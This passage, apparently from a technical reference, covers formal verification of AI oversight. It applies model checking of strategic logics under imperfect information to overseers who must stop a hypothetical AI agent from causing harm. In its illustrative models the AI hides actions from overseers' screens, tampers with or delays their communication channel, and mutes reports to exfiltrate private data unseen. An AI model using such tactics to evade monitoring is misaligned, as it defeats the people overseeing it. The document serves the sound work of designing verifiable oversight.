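Berthon and colleagues note that model checking ATL* is nonelementary under hierarchical observation, and it is also nonelementary under the static and dynamic conditions. The main cause is the number of levels, because each overseer with a different view can add another exponential. Raising 2 to the power of 10 gives 1,024, and raising 2 to the power of 1,024 gives a number with 309 digits. This growth is the worst case. The small example stays tiny because R sees the exact state and O never has to consider more than two possible states. But a long chain of command with a slightly different view at each level is probably the wrong design if anyone wants to verify it.

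The ranking must also be total. If a second reviewer sees the reports and the budget while R sees the reports and the log, neither ranks above the other, and the theorem no longer applies. Berthon and colleagues report that for specifications in alternating-time logic, distributed synthesis is decidable exactly for hierarchical architectures, so passing Finkbeiner and Schewe's test for information forks is not enough.

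A better view does not give R more power. In the small example, R now knows of every risk but still cannot stop the work alone. If both follow the instruction "press if you know that there is a risk", R presses, O does not, and harm follows. C2 also remains false, because O's screen has not changed.

### When strategies stay in force

In ATL*, each new ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ discards earlier strategies. Berthon and colleagues also study ATL* with strategy context, where agents keep their strategies until the formula replaces them or releases the agents from them. A designer can then require that O have a rule such that, while O follows it, R can prevent harm. The four-step procedure fails for such formulas because the truth of the inner claim depends on the strategy already in force, and there are infinitely many possible strategies.

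The order of nesting matters here. Model checking is decidable for all hierarchical instances. A formula and a model form such an instance if the members of each coalition can be ranked by what they observe, and if every agent in an inner operator observes at least as much as every agent in the operators around it. The requirement about O's rule qualifies once R sees O's screen, but it does not if O and R are swapped. "O and R have strategies against which A has no strategy that leads to harm" also qualifies, because A is innermost and sees everything. "For every strategy of A, O and R have a reply" does not, because A comes first and sees more than they do. The decidable order is therefore the cautious one, in which the overseers commit to their strategies before the AI does.

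The proof unfolds the model into an infinite tree of histories. A strategy labels each history with a move, and it is uniform if histories that look the same to the agent have the same label. The ability operators become quantifiers over labellings. Model checking for the resulting logic is decidable when the labelling chosen by each inner quantifier can depend on at least as much of the state as those chosen by the outer ones.

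### Publishing every action

A hierarchy may be unacceptable where two overseers must see different things, for example because neither has clearance for the other's data. In *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions*, Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues allow such differences and restrict the actions instead. They require that whenever the players make different joint moves in two states that any agent cannot tell apart, that agent can tell the resulting states apart. The easiest way to satisfy this condition is to record the latest joint move in the state and show it to everyone.

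When all actions are public, two histories can look alike to an agent only if they contain the same moves. The current state and the joint move determine the next state, so the agent can be unsure only of the initial state. With k initial states, at most k histories can look alike, however long the run lasts, but the undecidability proof needs a chain of histories that grows without limit.

In the small example, publishing every action removes the problem. There is only one initial state, and A's choices of data and destination are actions, so O and R always know the exact state without looking at their screens. C1 becomes a question about perfect information, and C2 becomes true.

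A variant, also original to this reference, shows what the condition still allows. A works with eight files, each either private or public, so there are 2⁸ = 256 initial states. O knows the status of files 1 to 4, and R knows the status of files 5 to 8. In each round, everyone sees which file A opens and whether A makes an internal or external call. An external call with a private file is a risk, and both overseers must press to stop the work. They can agree that on any external call, the overseer who does not know the file's status presses, and the one who does know it presses only if the file is private. The work then stops only when there is a risk. The overseers' information is incomparable throughout, so the results on hierarchies do not apply, but C1 is still decidable.

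Public moves also carry information. If A makes an external call with file 2 and O does not press, R learns that file 2 is public. Belardinelli and colleagues use the example of the muddy children puzzle, in which each child sees every forehead but its own. The father sees them all and can make one of two announcements per round. If he doesn't have to be truthful, he can use the announcements as a code, making a particular one in round i exactly when child i is muddy. After n rounds, all n children know whether they are muddy. O could signal to R about its four files in the same way, though A would see the signals too.

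### Three kinds of knowledge at no extra cost in complexity class

Belardinelli and colleagues prove their result for ATL* with operators for what one agent knows, what is common knowledge in a group, and what the group would know if its members pooled their information. For a fixed number of agents, model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as for ATL* with perfect information. They evaluate formulas after a history, so players in a nested claim keep what they have learned. The result covers both objective and subjective ability.

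Including common knowledge is striking because it depends on chains of look-alike histories, which in general can grow without limit and make model checking undecidable. When all actions are public, however, every history in a chain contains the same moves, so there are at most k histories to check.

The proof builds a finite automaton for each part of the formula and each initial state. The automaton reads the sequence of joint moves and accepts if that part of the formula is true at the end. For K_O risk, the automaton runs the automata for risk from all initial states in parallel, tracks which initial states O has not yet ruled out, and accepts if the automata for all of those states accept. For ability, the proof represents a joint strategy as a tree that branches with every joint move. A second automaton keeps one bit for each pair of initial states, recording whether an overseer still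 cannot tell them apart. Until the overseer can, the strategy must prescribe the same move for that overseer in both cases. C1 is true if this automaton, combined with one for the goal, accepts some tree. The proof also implies that any coalition that can succeed can do so with finite memory.

The number of possible initial states, k, matters a great deal in practice. A single knowledge operator can turn automata with m states each into one with (2·|S|·m)^k states, where |S| is the number of states in the model. For a seven-state model with m = 2, this is 28 states if k = 1. The published bound replaces k with |S|, which gives about 13.5 billion. With 256 initial states, as in the file example, a direct implementation would be infeasible.

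### What the AI would have to reveal

The condition covers every agent's moves and chance events. If a customer sends a confidential message in round 40 and only R sees it, that private move breaks the condition. Any hidden facts must be present from the start, like the status of the files. A's plans can stay hidden, because a strategy is not an action, but both overseers must see every tool call, message and file access as it happens.

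If A can make a call that leaves no trace on O's screen, two histories with different moves look the same to O and the condition fails. The number of look-alike histories may then grow in every round. *Decidable Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Bounded Private Actions* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) shows that model checking remains decidable if all moves are public after some fixed round b. This deadline helps because there are only finitely many histories of length b, and they can be treated as the initial states. The result holds for a much richer language than ATL*, one whose formulas can name strategies and describe patterns of events. The memory required to check these formulas can grow as a stack of exponents whose height increases with the length of the formula.

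A private phase for setting up a task could meet this condition, but permission to act privately whenever necessary would not, even if the AI rarely used it. Dima and Ţiplea's proof works because A can put off settling for an arbitrarily long time and because O and R never see each other's moves.

Broadcast systems, described earlier as a decidable case for knowledge requirements, are a different class from systems with public actions. In a broadcast system, an agent may change its own private state by private moves, while all agents receive the same observation of the environment. With public actions, an agent's private state may also change in response to what others do. Belardinelli and colleagues show that neither class contains the other.

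Later work extends the result for public actions to claims about incentives. *Verification of multi-agent systems with public actions against strategy logic* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2020) proves that model checking is still decidable for strategy logic with a test for whether two strategies are equal. This logic can express that a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, so a designer could check whether an overseer would gain by departing from the agreed rule. Belardinelli and colleagues prefer public actions to hierarchies because they find them better suited to modelling rational agents. But a rational AI could also want to hide something, so oversight needs a mechanism outside the model to enforce the assumption that actions are public.

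### Letting the overseers act as one

Dima and colleagues change how the coalition makes decisions and leave the AI's actions unchanged. In their logic, a joint strategy assigns moves to sequences of the members' combined observations. They describe this as a virtual supervisor who receives what each member sees and tells each member what to do next. This makes O and R a single player who sees both screens.

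In one example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, work at the same company. Each morning, each of them receives a short task or a long one, but they never both get the long one. After work, one of them has to fetch their child from the nursery and the other has to do the shopping. The supermarket closes early, so whoever has the long task cannot shop. Unless they phone each other, anyone with a short task must go shopping, because the other might have the long one. If both have short tasks, both go shopping and nobody fetches the child. No pair of separate strategies works every day, but a supervisor who hears from both can assign the errands.

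The model-checking algorithm pairs each state with the set of states that the coalition considers possible, as in the powerset construction for a single overseer. When the coalition has to reach a goal eventually, it may be unable to see when it does so, and may reach the goal at different times on runs it cannot tell apart. The algorithm therefore also tracks which of the possible states the game could have arrived at without yet reaching the goal. The coalition succeeds if this subset becomes empty on every branch. For C1, the coalition only has to keep harmful states out of the full set of states it considers possible.

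One such check takes at most exponential time, but nested operators can take longer because the algorithm may split the states again for each coalition. A model with 5 states has up to 5 × 2⁴ = 80 pairs, and splitting them again could produce 80 × 2⁷⁹ pairs, or about 5 × 10²⁵. Belardinelli and colleagues describe the problem as decidable and nonelementary.

In the small example, the supervisor always knows the exact state and tells both overseers to press only in the risk state, so C1 and the stricter formula that forbids pointless halts are both true. C2 is still false, because the supervisor sends only instructions and O presses without learning why. Dima and colleagues chose this design deliberately, because if members shared their observations, each would know more when it later acted alone or in a different coalition. If O and R read each other's screens in every round, we have a different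 model, in which both have the same observations. C2 is true in that model because O sees the destination of each call.

Either way, the exchange must be accurate and complete. If A runs the channel and can alter what passes through it, the pooled observations may be false, and we can conclude nothing about the actual overseers from a positive answer. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* also proves decidability for systems whose processes share data privately, but it is intended for the opposite purpose, detecting attacks by colluding parties.

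### When the exchange is late

Suppose O and R receive each other's observations one round late. The supervisor then no longer works, because it would have to base O's move on a log entry O has not yet received. The following argument, which is original to this reference, shows that a fixed delay still preserves decidability.

In every round, O and R both know everything that either of them saw up to the previous round. A hypothetical supervisor who knows exactly this much chooses a rule for each overseer, which assigns a move to every reading that might appear next on that overseer's own screen. O and R can both work out the rules from their shared history, and each applies their own rule to a reading that the other has not seen. There is again only one player with imperfect information, so the powerset construction applies.

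The drawback is that the supervisor has more moves to choose from. In the small example, O has two possible readings and two moves, which makes four rules. R also has four, so the supervisor chooses among 16 pairs. If the delay is three rounds, each rule must cover eight possible sequences of recent readings, which makes 2⁸ = 256 rules for each overseer and 65,536 pairs. The same method works if R sees O's screen with a fixed delay.

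If messages between O and R can be delayed without limit, no algorithm decides C1 in general. Any game between the overseers and A can be extended with messages between O and R that A can hold back forever. If O and R can win the original game, they can win the extended one by ignoring the messages. If they can win the extended game, they can win even when A holds back every message, so they can also win the original. C1 therefore has the same answer in both games, and an algorithm that decided it with these messages would also decide it without them, which is impossible in general. An oversight team that relies on exchanging information therefore needs a guaranteed delivery deadline and a channel that the AI does not control.

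### Imperfect information as a comparison of runs

O breaks uniformity if it moves differently on two runs that look the same to it, so a single run cannot show a violation. Computer scientists call a requirement that relates several runs a hyperproperty. A standard example from security is that any two runs with the same public input must have the same public output, so that the output cannot reveal a secret.

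Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties*, turn this observation into an exact correspondence between two logics. In strategy logic with imperfect information, each strategy comes with a specification of what it may depend on. In HyperSL, strategies may depend on everything, but a formula can compare the runs they produce. The paper shows how to translate every model-checking question in either logic into a question in the other, as long as no claims about strategies occur inside temporal operators.

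C1 satisfies this restriction. Its HyperSL translation is true when there are uniform strategies x for O and y for R such that harm never occurs, whatever A does. To express that x is uniform, the formula compares any two runs on which O follows x and the others act freely. As long as the runs look the same to O, O's next move must be the same on both. The model must record everyone's latest move so that the formula can refer to it, but the translated formula is only moderately longer than the original.

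The reverse translation runs several copies of the system in parallel, one for each run that the formula compares, and lets each strategy observe only its own copy. An extra condition makes any strategy that appears in several copies behave identically in all of them. Comparing three runs requires 7³ = 343 combined states for a system with 7 states, and 20³ = 8,000 for a system with 20.

The correspondence provides a way to carry results and tools between the two logics, which could be useful if someone finds a decidable fragment of either. It does not add a decidable class to those above. Model checking is undecidable for both logics, and Beutner and Finkbeiner leave open whether the decidable parts of HyperSL match interesting kinds of imperfect information.

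*On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information*, by the same two researchers, applies hierarchical information to formulas that quantify over runs instead of strategies. For instance, "On some run, O knows p" means that there is a run such that p holds on every run that looks the same to O. The method creates one player for each run in the formula, and that player builds the run step by step. Each player sees only the runs that come before its own in the formula. This ranks the players by how much they see, so an algorithm can decide whether the players who build the "there is" runs can win together.

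Without limits on what players can observe, a player could win the game even when the claim being checked is false. Suppose a signal can be on or off in any step, and the claim is that there is a run whose third step matches the second step of every other run. This claim is false, but a player who could watch the other run unfold would see its second step in time to copy it, and would win.

A win for the players shows that the formula is true, but the formula may also be true when they lose, because a player who builds a run step by step cannot base choices on how the other runs will continue. The players always win on a true formula if all its "there is" quantifiers come before all its "for every" quantifiers. Checking the negation where necessary therefore settles every formula with at most one switch between the two kinds of quantifier. These switches correspond to the switches between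 knowledge and ignorance that raise the complexity of checking in Cohen and Lomuscio's analysis. "On some risky run, R knows that O does not know of the risk" has two switches, so a win for the players would confirm it, but a loss would not show whether it is true.

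## Overseers who remember a limited past

Hierarchies, public actions and shared screens make C1 decidable by changing what O and R observe. A designer who cannot change the screens can instead limit how much of the past O and R use. A strategy with bounded recall depends on at most the last n observations, and for any chosen n an algorithm can decide whether O and R have such a strategy that works. *Approximating Perfect Recall when Model Checking Strategic Abilities* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2022) uses this to approach the undecidable case, raising n step by step until it reaches an answer that more memory cannot change.

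### A window on the last n observations

An n-recall strategy for O assigns a move to every sequence of one to n observations. The sequence contains everything O has observed in the first n rounds, and only the n most recent observations after that. With n = 1 the strategy is memoryless, and with no limit on n it has perfect recall.

Belardinelli and colleagues illustrate this with another version of the shell game. The guesser sees where the shuffler puts the ball but has to wait m rounds before guessing. The guesser can be sure of winning exactly when the memory window n is greater than m, because otherwise the guesser no longer remembers where the ball went when it is time to guess.

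To check an n-recall claim, the algorithm first builds a larger model whose states are sequences of up to n original states. An agent's observation in one of these states consists of its last n observations in the original model, so a memoryless strategy in the larger model is an n-recall strategy in the original. The algorithm for memoryless overseers can then check the claim on the larger model. For a fixed n, the complexity class is therefore the same as without memory. If n is part of the input, the check can take exponential time, because a model with |S| states can grow to about |S|ⁿ states.

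The number of strategies grows even faster. With 10 observations and 3 actions, a memoryless overseer has 59,049 strategies. An overseer who recalls two steps has 10 + 100 = 110 possible observation histories and therefore 3¹¹⁰ strategies, or about 3 × 10⁵². With a third step, there are 1,110 histories, and the number of strategies has 530 digits.

### Why a "no" needs a strategy behind it

As with memoryless strategies, if C1 holds for overseers with limited memory, it also holds for overseers with more memory. If it doesn't hold, more memory may change the result. For example, if the guesser has to wait ten rounds, there is no winning strategy with n = 10, but there is one with n = 11.

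For claims about what the AI cannot do, "yes" is the answer that may change as n grows. In the earlier example of the muted reports, where A's console always shows "ready", C2 is true for n = 1. With n = 2, A can mute the reports when it has seen "ready" once and send the private data when it has seen it twice, so C2 is false.

Belardinelli and colleagues solve both problems with a third truth value. For a given n, the claim that a coalition can guarantee a goal is

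- true if the coalition has a uniform n-recall strategy that guarantees the goal;
- false if all the other agents together have a uniform n-recall strategy that guarantees the opposite;
- undefined in all other cases.

Negation swaps true and false and leaves undefined as it is.

Each definite answer now depends on a strategy that someone has. They can keep using that strategy as n grows, up to and including perfect recall, so the answer never changes. The two definite answers also cannot conflict. If O and R had a strategy that always prevents harm and A had one that always causes it, there would be a run in which all three follow their strategies, and harm would both occur and not occur in that run. The same argument applies to nested formulas, working outward from the innermost claim.

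With the muted reports, C2 is now undefined for n = 1. A has no memoryless strategy for creating a risk that O does not know about, and O and R have no way to prevent such a risk. C2 is false for n = 2 and every larger n.

If the algorithm computed K_O from the same window, O would know more as n grew, and an answer could change. We can avoid this by first pairing each state with O's knowledge set, as in the exact check of C2, and marking the blind pairs, those with a risk that O does not know about. These marks stay fixed as n grows.

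The third truth value also makes "true" a stronger answer for C2. In the usual semantics, C2 is true if A cannot force a blind pair. In the three-valued semantics, it is true only if O and R have a strategy for avoiding blind pairs. This condition, ⟨⟨O,R⟩⟩G(risk → K_O risk), is undecidable with perfect recall, but the method can confirm it in some cases.

### Raising n until an answer appears

For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the procedure does the following:

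1. Build the model of sequences of up to n states.
2. Translate the formula into two ordinary ability formulas, one for "definitely true" and one for "definitely false". For C1, these are ⟨⟨O,R⟩⟩G ¬harm and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F harm.
3. Check both formulas with memoryless uniform strategies.
4. Stop if either is true. Otherwise, increase n by one.

In the small example, n = 1 is enough to settle both C1, which is true, and C2, which is false.

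The method is sound but incomplete. It may never stop, because sometimes neither side can force a result, however much it remembers. Belardinelli and colleagues mention matching pennies, in which two players each choose a side of a coin and one of them wins if the sides match. The two-file example is a similar stalemate if O picks a file in the same round that A makes its call. C2 is then true in the usual semantics but undefined for every n.

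For C1, a computer can alternate between this search and the one described in the section on the undecidability proof, which lists all strategies for the first n rounds and eventually refutes every false instance of C1 (the combination is this reference's own). One of the two searches will give an answer unless C1 is true but no fixed window is long enough for O and R.

The three-valued method also handles claims that mix ability with its denial. In the paper's voting example, a coercer wants people to vote for candidate 1 and hand over proof. The claim is that whatever a voter does next, the coercer will have a strategy for punishing those who do not comply and sparing those who do. This claim has much the same structure as the requirement that A cannot take away the overseers' power to prevent harm. For such claims, a "yes" or a "no" under the usual semantics may not hold when memory is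 added.

### Experiments with the extended MCMAS

Belardinelli and colleagues built the procedure into MCMAS-BR, an experimental extension of MCMAS. It reads the same kind of model file as MCMAS and accepts ATL formulas. The user sets the highest n to try, and all agents have the same n. The tests ran on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory and a time limit of one hour.

The shell game tests had 20 or 30 shells and 20 or 24 waiting rounds, and asked whether the guesser can be sure of winning. In the voting tests, the coercer has to wait six or eight rounds between receiving a proof and deciding on the punishment. A selection of the results:

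| Model | n | Reachable histories | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 shells, 20 waiting rounds | 17 | 7,221 | undefined | 97 s |
| 20 shells, 20 waiting rounds | 21 | 8,821 | true | 73 s |
| 20 shells, 20 waiting rounds | 25 | 10,421 | true | 180 s |
| 30 shells, 24 waiting rounds | 17 | 16,051 | undefined | 528 s |
| 30 shells, 24 waiting rounds | 21 | not reported | none | over 1 hour |
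| 2 voters, 6 waiting rounds | 7 | 317 | true | 19 s |
| 2 voters, 8 waiting rounds | 9 | 397 | true | 463 s |
| 2 voters, 8 waiting rounds | 11 | 445 | true | 3,130 s |
| 3 voters, 6 waiting rounds | 5 | 1,401 | undefined | 623 s |
| 3 voters, 6 waiting rounds | 7 | 7,025 | none | over 1 hour |

Definite answers appeared only when n was greater than the number of waiting rounds, as the theory predicts. With 20 shells and 24 waiting rounds, the answer was undefined for n = 21 and true for n = 25. The tool can take longer to return an undefined answer than a definite one at a larger n, because it has to complete the search instead of stopping at the first strategy that works.

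The paper concludes that recall of about 20 steps, with more than 10⁸⁵ possible histories, is feasible for some protocols. But that figure counts every conceivable sequence of states, and the game being modelled can produce only 22,771 of them, because almost nothing varies between hiding the ball and guessing. An overseer's log would vary much more. If each entry could take just two values, independently of the others, there would be about a million possible sequences of 20 entries. The voting results are also less encouraging than the 20-step result, because adding a third voter pushed the check past the time limit.

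### A warning that drops out of the window

This example is original to this reference. O alone decides whether to approve or cancel a task. At the start, O's screen shows either "warning" or "clear" for one round. It then stays blank for as long as A chooses before showing the prompt "approve or cancel?". O must cancel after "warning" and approve after "clear".

Suppose O remembers the last 100 observations. If A keeps the screen blank for 100 rounds, O's window then contains 99 blanks and the prompt, whatever the screen showed at the start. O therefore gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one of them. If the window is longer, A just has to wait longer. So O cannot guarantee a correct answer, but A cannot force a mistake either, because O might guess correctly. The three-valued answer is therefore undefined for every n, and the procedure never stops.

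Yet O only needs to remember whether there was a warning, which takes one bit. Vester (2013), in *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*, studies strategies of this kind, in which players choose what to store. Such a strategy is a machine with k memory values. In each round, the player's current observation and memory value determine the player's move and the next memory value.

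O's machine needs two memory values, 0 and 1. It starts at 0, switches to 1 if it reads "warning" and never switches back. At the prompt, O cancels if the value is 1 and approves if it is 0. A checker that allows two memory values has at most 1,024 machines to try for this example, so it finds this one easily.

Because O acts alone, the powerset construction also solves the problem. The set of states that O considers possible is a finite memory, and here it records whether there was a warning. The designer could also remove the need for memory by leaving the warning on the screen until O has answered.

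Neither kind of strategy can always replace the other compactly. Belardinelli and colleagues show that a small machine can outperform long windows. Their example is a three-value machine, much like O's, that waits for one of two signals and then repeats the corresponding action for ever. A machine can imitate any window, but it may need a great many memory values. If there are ten possible readings, a machine imitating a window of six observations may have to store the previous five, which takes 100,000 values.

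When an overseer needs to remember only a little, machines leave a checker with far fewer candidates. With 10 observations and 3 actions, there are 6²⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, machines with two memory values, compared with 3 × 10⁵² strategies for a window of two. (The terminology varies: *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "bounded recall" for strategies that a finite-state machine carries out, and finds the same complexity bounds for them as for memoryless ones.)

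To check a claim for a given k, Vester guesses a machine for each member of the coalition and combines these machines with the model. Each combined state consists of a state of the model and everyone's memory values. An ordinary temporal model checker then tests the goal on every remaining run. The results under imperfect information are as follows, and each decidable problem is complete for its class:

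| What the coalition may remember | ATL | ATL* |
|---|---|---|
| the current observation only | Δ₂ᴾ | PSPACE |
| the last n observations, with n fixed | Δ₂ᴾ | PSPACE |
| one of k memory values, with k given | Δ₂ᴾ | PSPACE |
| any finite amount | undecidable | undecidable |
| everything | undecidable | undecidable |

### Does finite memory remove the barrier?

The undecidability theorem concerns overseers with unlimited memory. People forget, and every computer has a fixed amount of storage, so a natural objection is that the barrier is only theoretical.

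The objection is right if someone can state the limit. For example, C1 is decidable if O can remember one bit and R can remember two. A positive answer is useful even if the overseers can remember more, because they can still follow the same strategy. A developer who wants to certify C1 can therefore choose a small memory limit k and look for a strategy that works within it.

But the fourth row of the table concerns overseers who also have finite memory, and the question is undecidable for them too. Vester proves this for three players and a formula of the same form as C1. With our names for the players, the game works as follows. O and R wait until A sends them a signal. Each receives it at most once, and R receives it either in the same round as O or one round later. An overseer who receives the signal after v rounds must then spell out the v-th configuration of a Turing machine, which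 means its tape contents, head position and control state. A can apply one of three tests, and the overseers cannot tell which:

- If the signal comes after the first round, they must spell out the initial configuration.
- If both receive it in the same round, they must spell out the same configuration.
- If R receives it one round after O, R must spell out the configuration that follows O's.

The first test determines what O does after round 1. The third test then determines what R does after round 2, the second determines what O does after round 2, and so on. The only way to win is to spell out the correct configuration every time.

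With perfect recall, O and R can always do this, because they can count the rounds and simulate the machine. With finite memory, they may fail. An overseer's observation stops changing after the signal, so its memory value at the signal determines everything it spells out afterward. An overseer with k memory values can therefore produce at most k different configurations. Some finite k is enough exactly when the machine eventually repeats a configuration (a machine that halts counts as repeating its last one), and no algorithm can decide whether this happens.

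In these games, C1 is true for overseers with unlimited memory, whichever machine the game encodes. But it is undecidable whether some finite memory is enough, so there is no computable upper limit on how much memory to try. If we could compute from the model a k that is large enough whenever any finite memory is enough, a single check with that k would decide the question. There is such a limit for a single overseer with a safety goal, because one memory value for each set of possible states is always enough.

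The two versions of the question also differ in which answer a search can confirm. With perfect recall, a search can refute every false instance of C1 but cannot confirm every true one. With finite memory, trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on confirms every true instance, but the search never ends if no machine works. So the objection does help someone who wants a certificate, though a long search without success still doesn't prove that no machine works.

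Even a known memory limit can be too large for checking to be practical. The complexity result for a given k measures the input by k itself, not by the number of bits needed to store k values. If O has 30 bits of notes, k is about a billion. If R has the same, there are more than 10¹⁸ combinations of memory values for each state of the model. A real oversight team keeps tickets, logs and chat histories, which hold far more than 30 bits.

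A designer also should not use the objection to limit the AI. C1 leaves A unrestricted, but C2 is the claim that A lacks an ability, so the chosen k becomes a limit on A's memory. The muted reports showed that assuming such a limit is unsafe.

Limiting the length of the game is a more reliable solution. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (Alechina and Logan, 2018) studies systems in which every action consumes a resource that nobody can replenish, such as time, battery charge or a satellite's propellant. Every strategy then covers only finitely many steps, and model checking with imperfect information and perfect recall becomes decidable. An AI agent with a fixed number of tool calls could fit this description if each round uses at least one call. A positive result would then apply until the calls run out, and adding more would require a new check.

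In *Bounded Planning for Strategic Goals with Incomplete Information and Perfect Recall*, Huang instead puts the limit in the formula, which can require that a goal be reached or maintained within k steps. Model checking for such formulas is PSPACE-complete, and he implemented an algorithm for it in the model checker MCK. One test uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player does not know which of several fixed strategies the opponent is using but can work it out from earlier moves.

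This result is less useful for O and R because the semantics lets a coalition choose its next moves at each step using what its members know collectively. As with the virtual supervisor of Dima and colleagues, a positive answer may therefore depend on information that O and R, at separate screens, never exchange.

### Rules short enough for a person to follow

A strategy that needs little memory can still be useless to a human operator. For example, a table with a move for each of 110 observation histories is easy to store but hard to apply under pressure. Natural strategies instead limit the length of the instructions. Each is an ordered list of condition–action rules, and the player carries out the first rule whose condition is true. The last rule's condition is always true. In the small example, O's list is "if the report reads 'private', press; otherwise, wait", and R's is "if the log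 reads 'external', press; otherwise, wait".

The logic NatATL adds a limit k to each ability claim. The coalition must achieve its goal with lists of rules whose conditions have a total length of at most k. If the conditions may refer only to the current state, model checking takes polynomial time for a fixed k and is Δ₂ᴾ-complete if k is part of the input. Another version adds recall by using regular expressions as conditions, which are patterns that describe the whole history. In this version, the short rule "if there has ever been a warning, cancel" solves the warning example. Model checking with recall is in Δ₂ᴾ for a fixed k and in PSPACE if k is part of the input.

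Finding a suitable list takes the most computation, because the number of candidates can grow exponentially with k². With five propositions, three logical connectives and two actions, the published bound allows about 2⁸⁰ candidates for k = 5. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model, the open-weight Qwen3-32B, to generate candidates. Given a description of the game, the coalition, the goal and the limit k, Qwen3-32B proposed a list of rules for each member, and the model checker VITAMIN tested whether these lists achieved the goal within the limit. If they did not, Qwen3-32B could receive the checker's diagnosis and try again.

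Before working further on a failed case, the pipeline ran an ordinary ATL check to see whether the coalition had a strategy of any length, since a coalition with no strategy cannot have a short one.

The researchers built a dataset of 4,211 games by varying examples that five experts had modelled by hand. On the 1,411 games used for evaluation, they report 92 percent accuracy. In 41 cases, the language model proposed a strategy that failed the check. In 72 cases, it produced no valid strategy although the ATL check had not ruled one out. These figures exclude another 51 games in which the model's output reached the length limit. If we count those as failures, accuracy falls to about 89 percent.

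The 41 failed proposals did no harm because the checker rejected them. Someone could therefore use an untrusted AI to look for an oversight plan, as long as the checker and the model of the system are correct. A failed search is much weaker evidence, because the language model may have missed a short strategy unless the ATL check has ruled out every strategy.

Aruta and colleagues also compare running times. NatSTV, an existing tool for natural strategies, took about 0.8 seconds with 6 states and 312 seconds with 12, and timed out with 14. Their pipeline took about 70 seconds with 6 states and about 200 seconds with 50 states, a coalition of 11 agents and k = 100. But the pipeline may stop without an answer, so it is solving an easier problem than a tool that searches all the candidates.

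The experiment uses memoryless strategies, and its games do not specify which states an agent can tell apart, an omission that matters for oversight. A condition may therefore mention any fact about the current state. In the small example, the checker would accept "if there is a risk, press; otherwise, wait" for both O and R, although neither screen shows whether there is a risk. A designer could fix this by limiting each overseer's conditions to what their screen shows. Two states that look the same to an overseer would then trigger the same rule, so every accepted strategy would be uniform.

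## Bounding the answer with easier problems: fixpoints, perfect-information sub-models and runtime monitors

Raising n gives the overseers a little more memory at each attempt. Another way around the undecidability of C1 is to answer two easier questions that bound it. The lower bound is a stricter question than C1, so a "yes" shows that C1 is true, and the upper bound is a more lenient one, so a "no" shows that C1 is false.

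*Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2017) obtains the upper bound by assuming that the coalition sees everything. The ordinary algorithm for perfect information computes this bound quickly. If O and R could not prevent harm even when seeing everything, they cannot do it with their actual screens. A lower bound is harder to construct because the most natural candidate gives wrong answers.

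### Why the usual computation fails

The perfect-information algorithm for C1 keeps removing states from which O and R cannot stay within the remaining set. The set left at the end is called a fixpoint. To adapt this algorithm to imperfect information, it is not enough to require, in each state, a joint rule that works in every state that O or R considers possible there. The following example, original to this reference, shows this.

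This example keeps the four working states of the small example but replaces the stop buttons with two procedures. In each round, O and R each choose procedure 1 or 2. They must choose different procedures in the risk state and the same procedure in the other three. If they do, A picks the next working state. Any other combination leads to harm.

No rule works in all four states. For O and R to match in the three harmless states, O's choice at "public" must equal R's choices at "internal" and "external", and O's choice at "private" must equal R's choice at "internal". All four choices are then the same, so O and R also match in the risk state, which leads to harm. C1 is therefore false. Memory does not help, because A can pick a state where the rule fails in the first round.

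The adapted computation still removes none of the working states. In the risk state, O knows that the data is private and R knows that the call is external, so both rule out the state with public data and an internal call. The computation then finds a rule that works in the other three states: O chooses 1 at "private" and 2 at "public", while R chooses 1 at "internal" and 2 at "external". Each of the other working states also rules out one state and passes with its own rule. These rules contradict each other, but the computation never compares them, so it wrongly evaluates C1 as true.

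Jamroga and colleagues show, using a different model with two agents, that the same thing can happen when a group must eventually reach a goal. For a single agent, the adapted computation never gives a false "yes" if the agent must also know when it has reached the goal.

### A lower bound built on common knowledge

The repair is to find one rule for all the states that could lead to such contradictions. Put two states in the same cluster if a chain of states connects them in which O or R cannot tell each state from the next. These clusters are the sets of states that matter for common knowledge. The lower bound for C1 then works as follows:

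1. Start with all clusters that contain no harmful state.
2. Remove a cluster unless O and R have a single uniform memoryless rule that leads from every state in it to a remaining cluster, whatever A does.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

If the start state's cluster remains, C1 is true. Neither overseer ever confuses two states from different clusters, so the rules for the remaining clusters fit together into one uniform strategy. (The paper's definition of a step also allows zero steps, which would make this bound true whenever safety is common knowledge at the outset. The proof needs at least one step, as in the description here.)

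In the game with two procedures, the four working states form one cluster and no rule works in all of them. The computation removes the cluster and then the start state, so the lower bound is false, as it should be. In the original small example, the four working states also form one cluster, but pressing at "private" and at "external" keeps all of them safe, so the lower bound is true.

A "yes" from the lower bound also holds for overseers who remember everything, by the implication chain in the first section. A "no" from the upper bound also holds for them, because memory adds nothing to C1 under perfect information. The two bounds can therefore settle some instances of the undecidable problem. However, Jamroga and colleagues designed them for memoryless strategies and expect that satisfactory bounds for perfect recall will need a substantial extension.

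For goals the coalition must eventually reach, the lower bound uses what the paper calls a steadfast next step. Suppose O presses "retry" until a task stops, which takes one or two rounds, and the screen looks the same throughout. An ordinary next step would require the task to stop after the same number of rounds in every case O considers possible, whereas a steadfast one lets O continue within the cluster for as long as necessary.

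For a single overseer, computing the lower bound takes time proportional to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula. For two or more, the problem is between NP and Δ₂ᴾ, but the difficulty depends on the size of the largest cluster rather than the whole model, so the lower bound saves the most computation when the overseers' screens are nearly identical. In the small example, all the working states are in one cluster, so the computation searches the same 16 joint strategies as the exact memoryless check.

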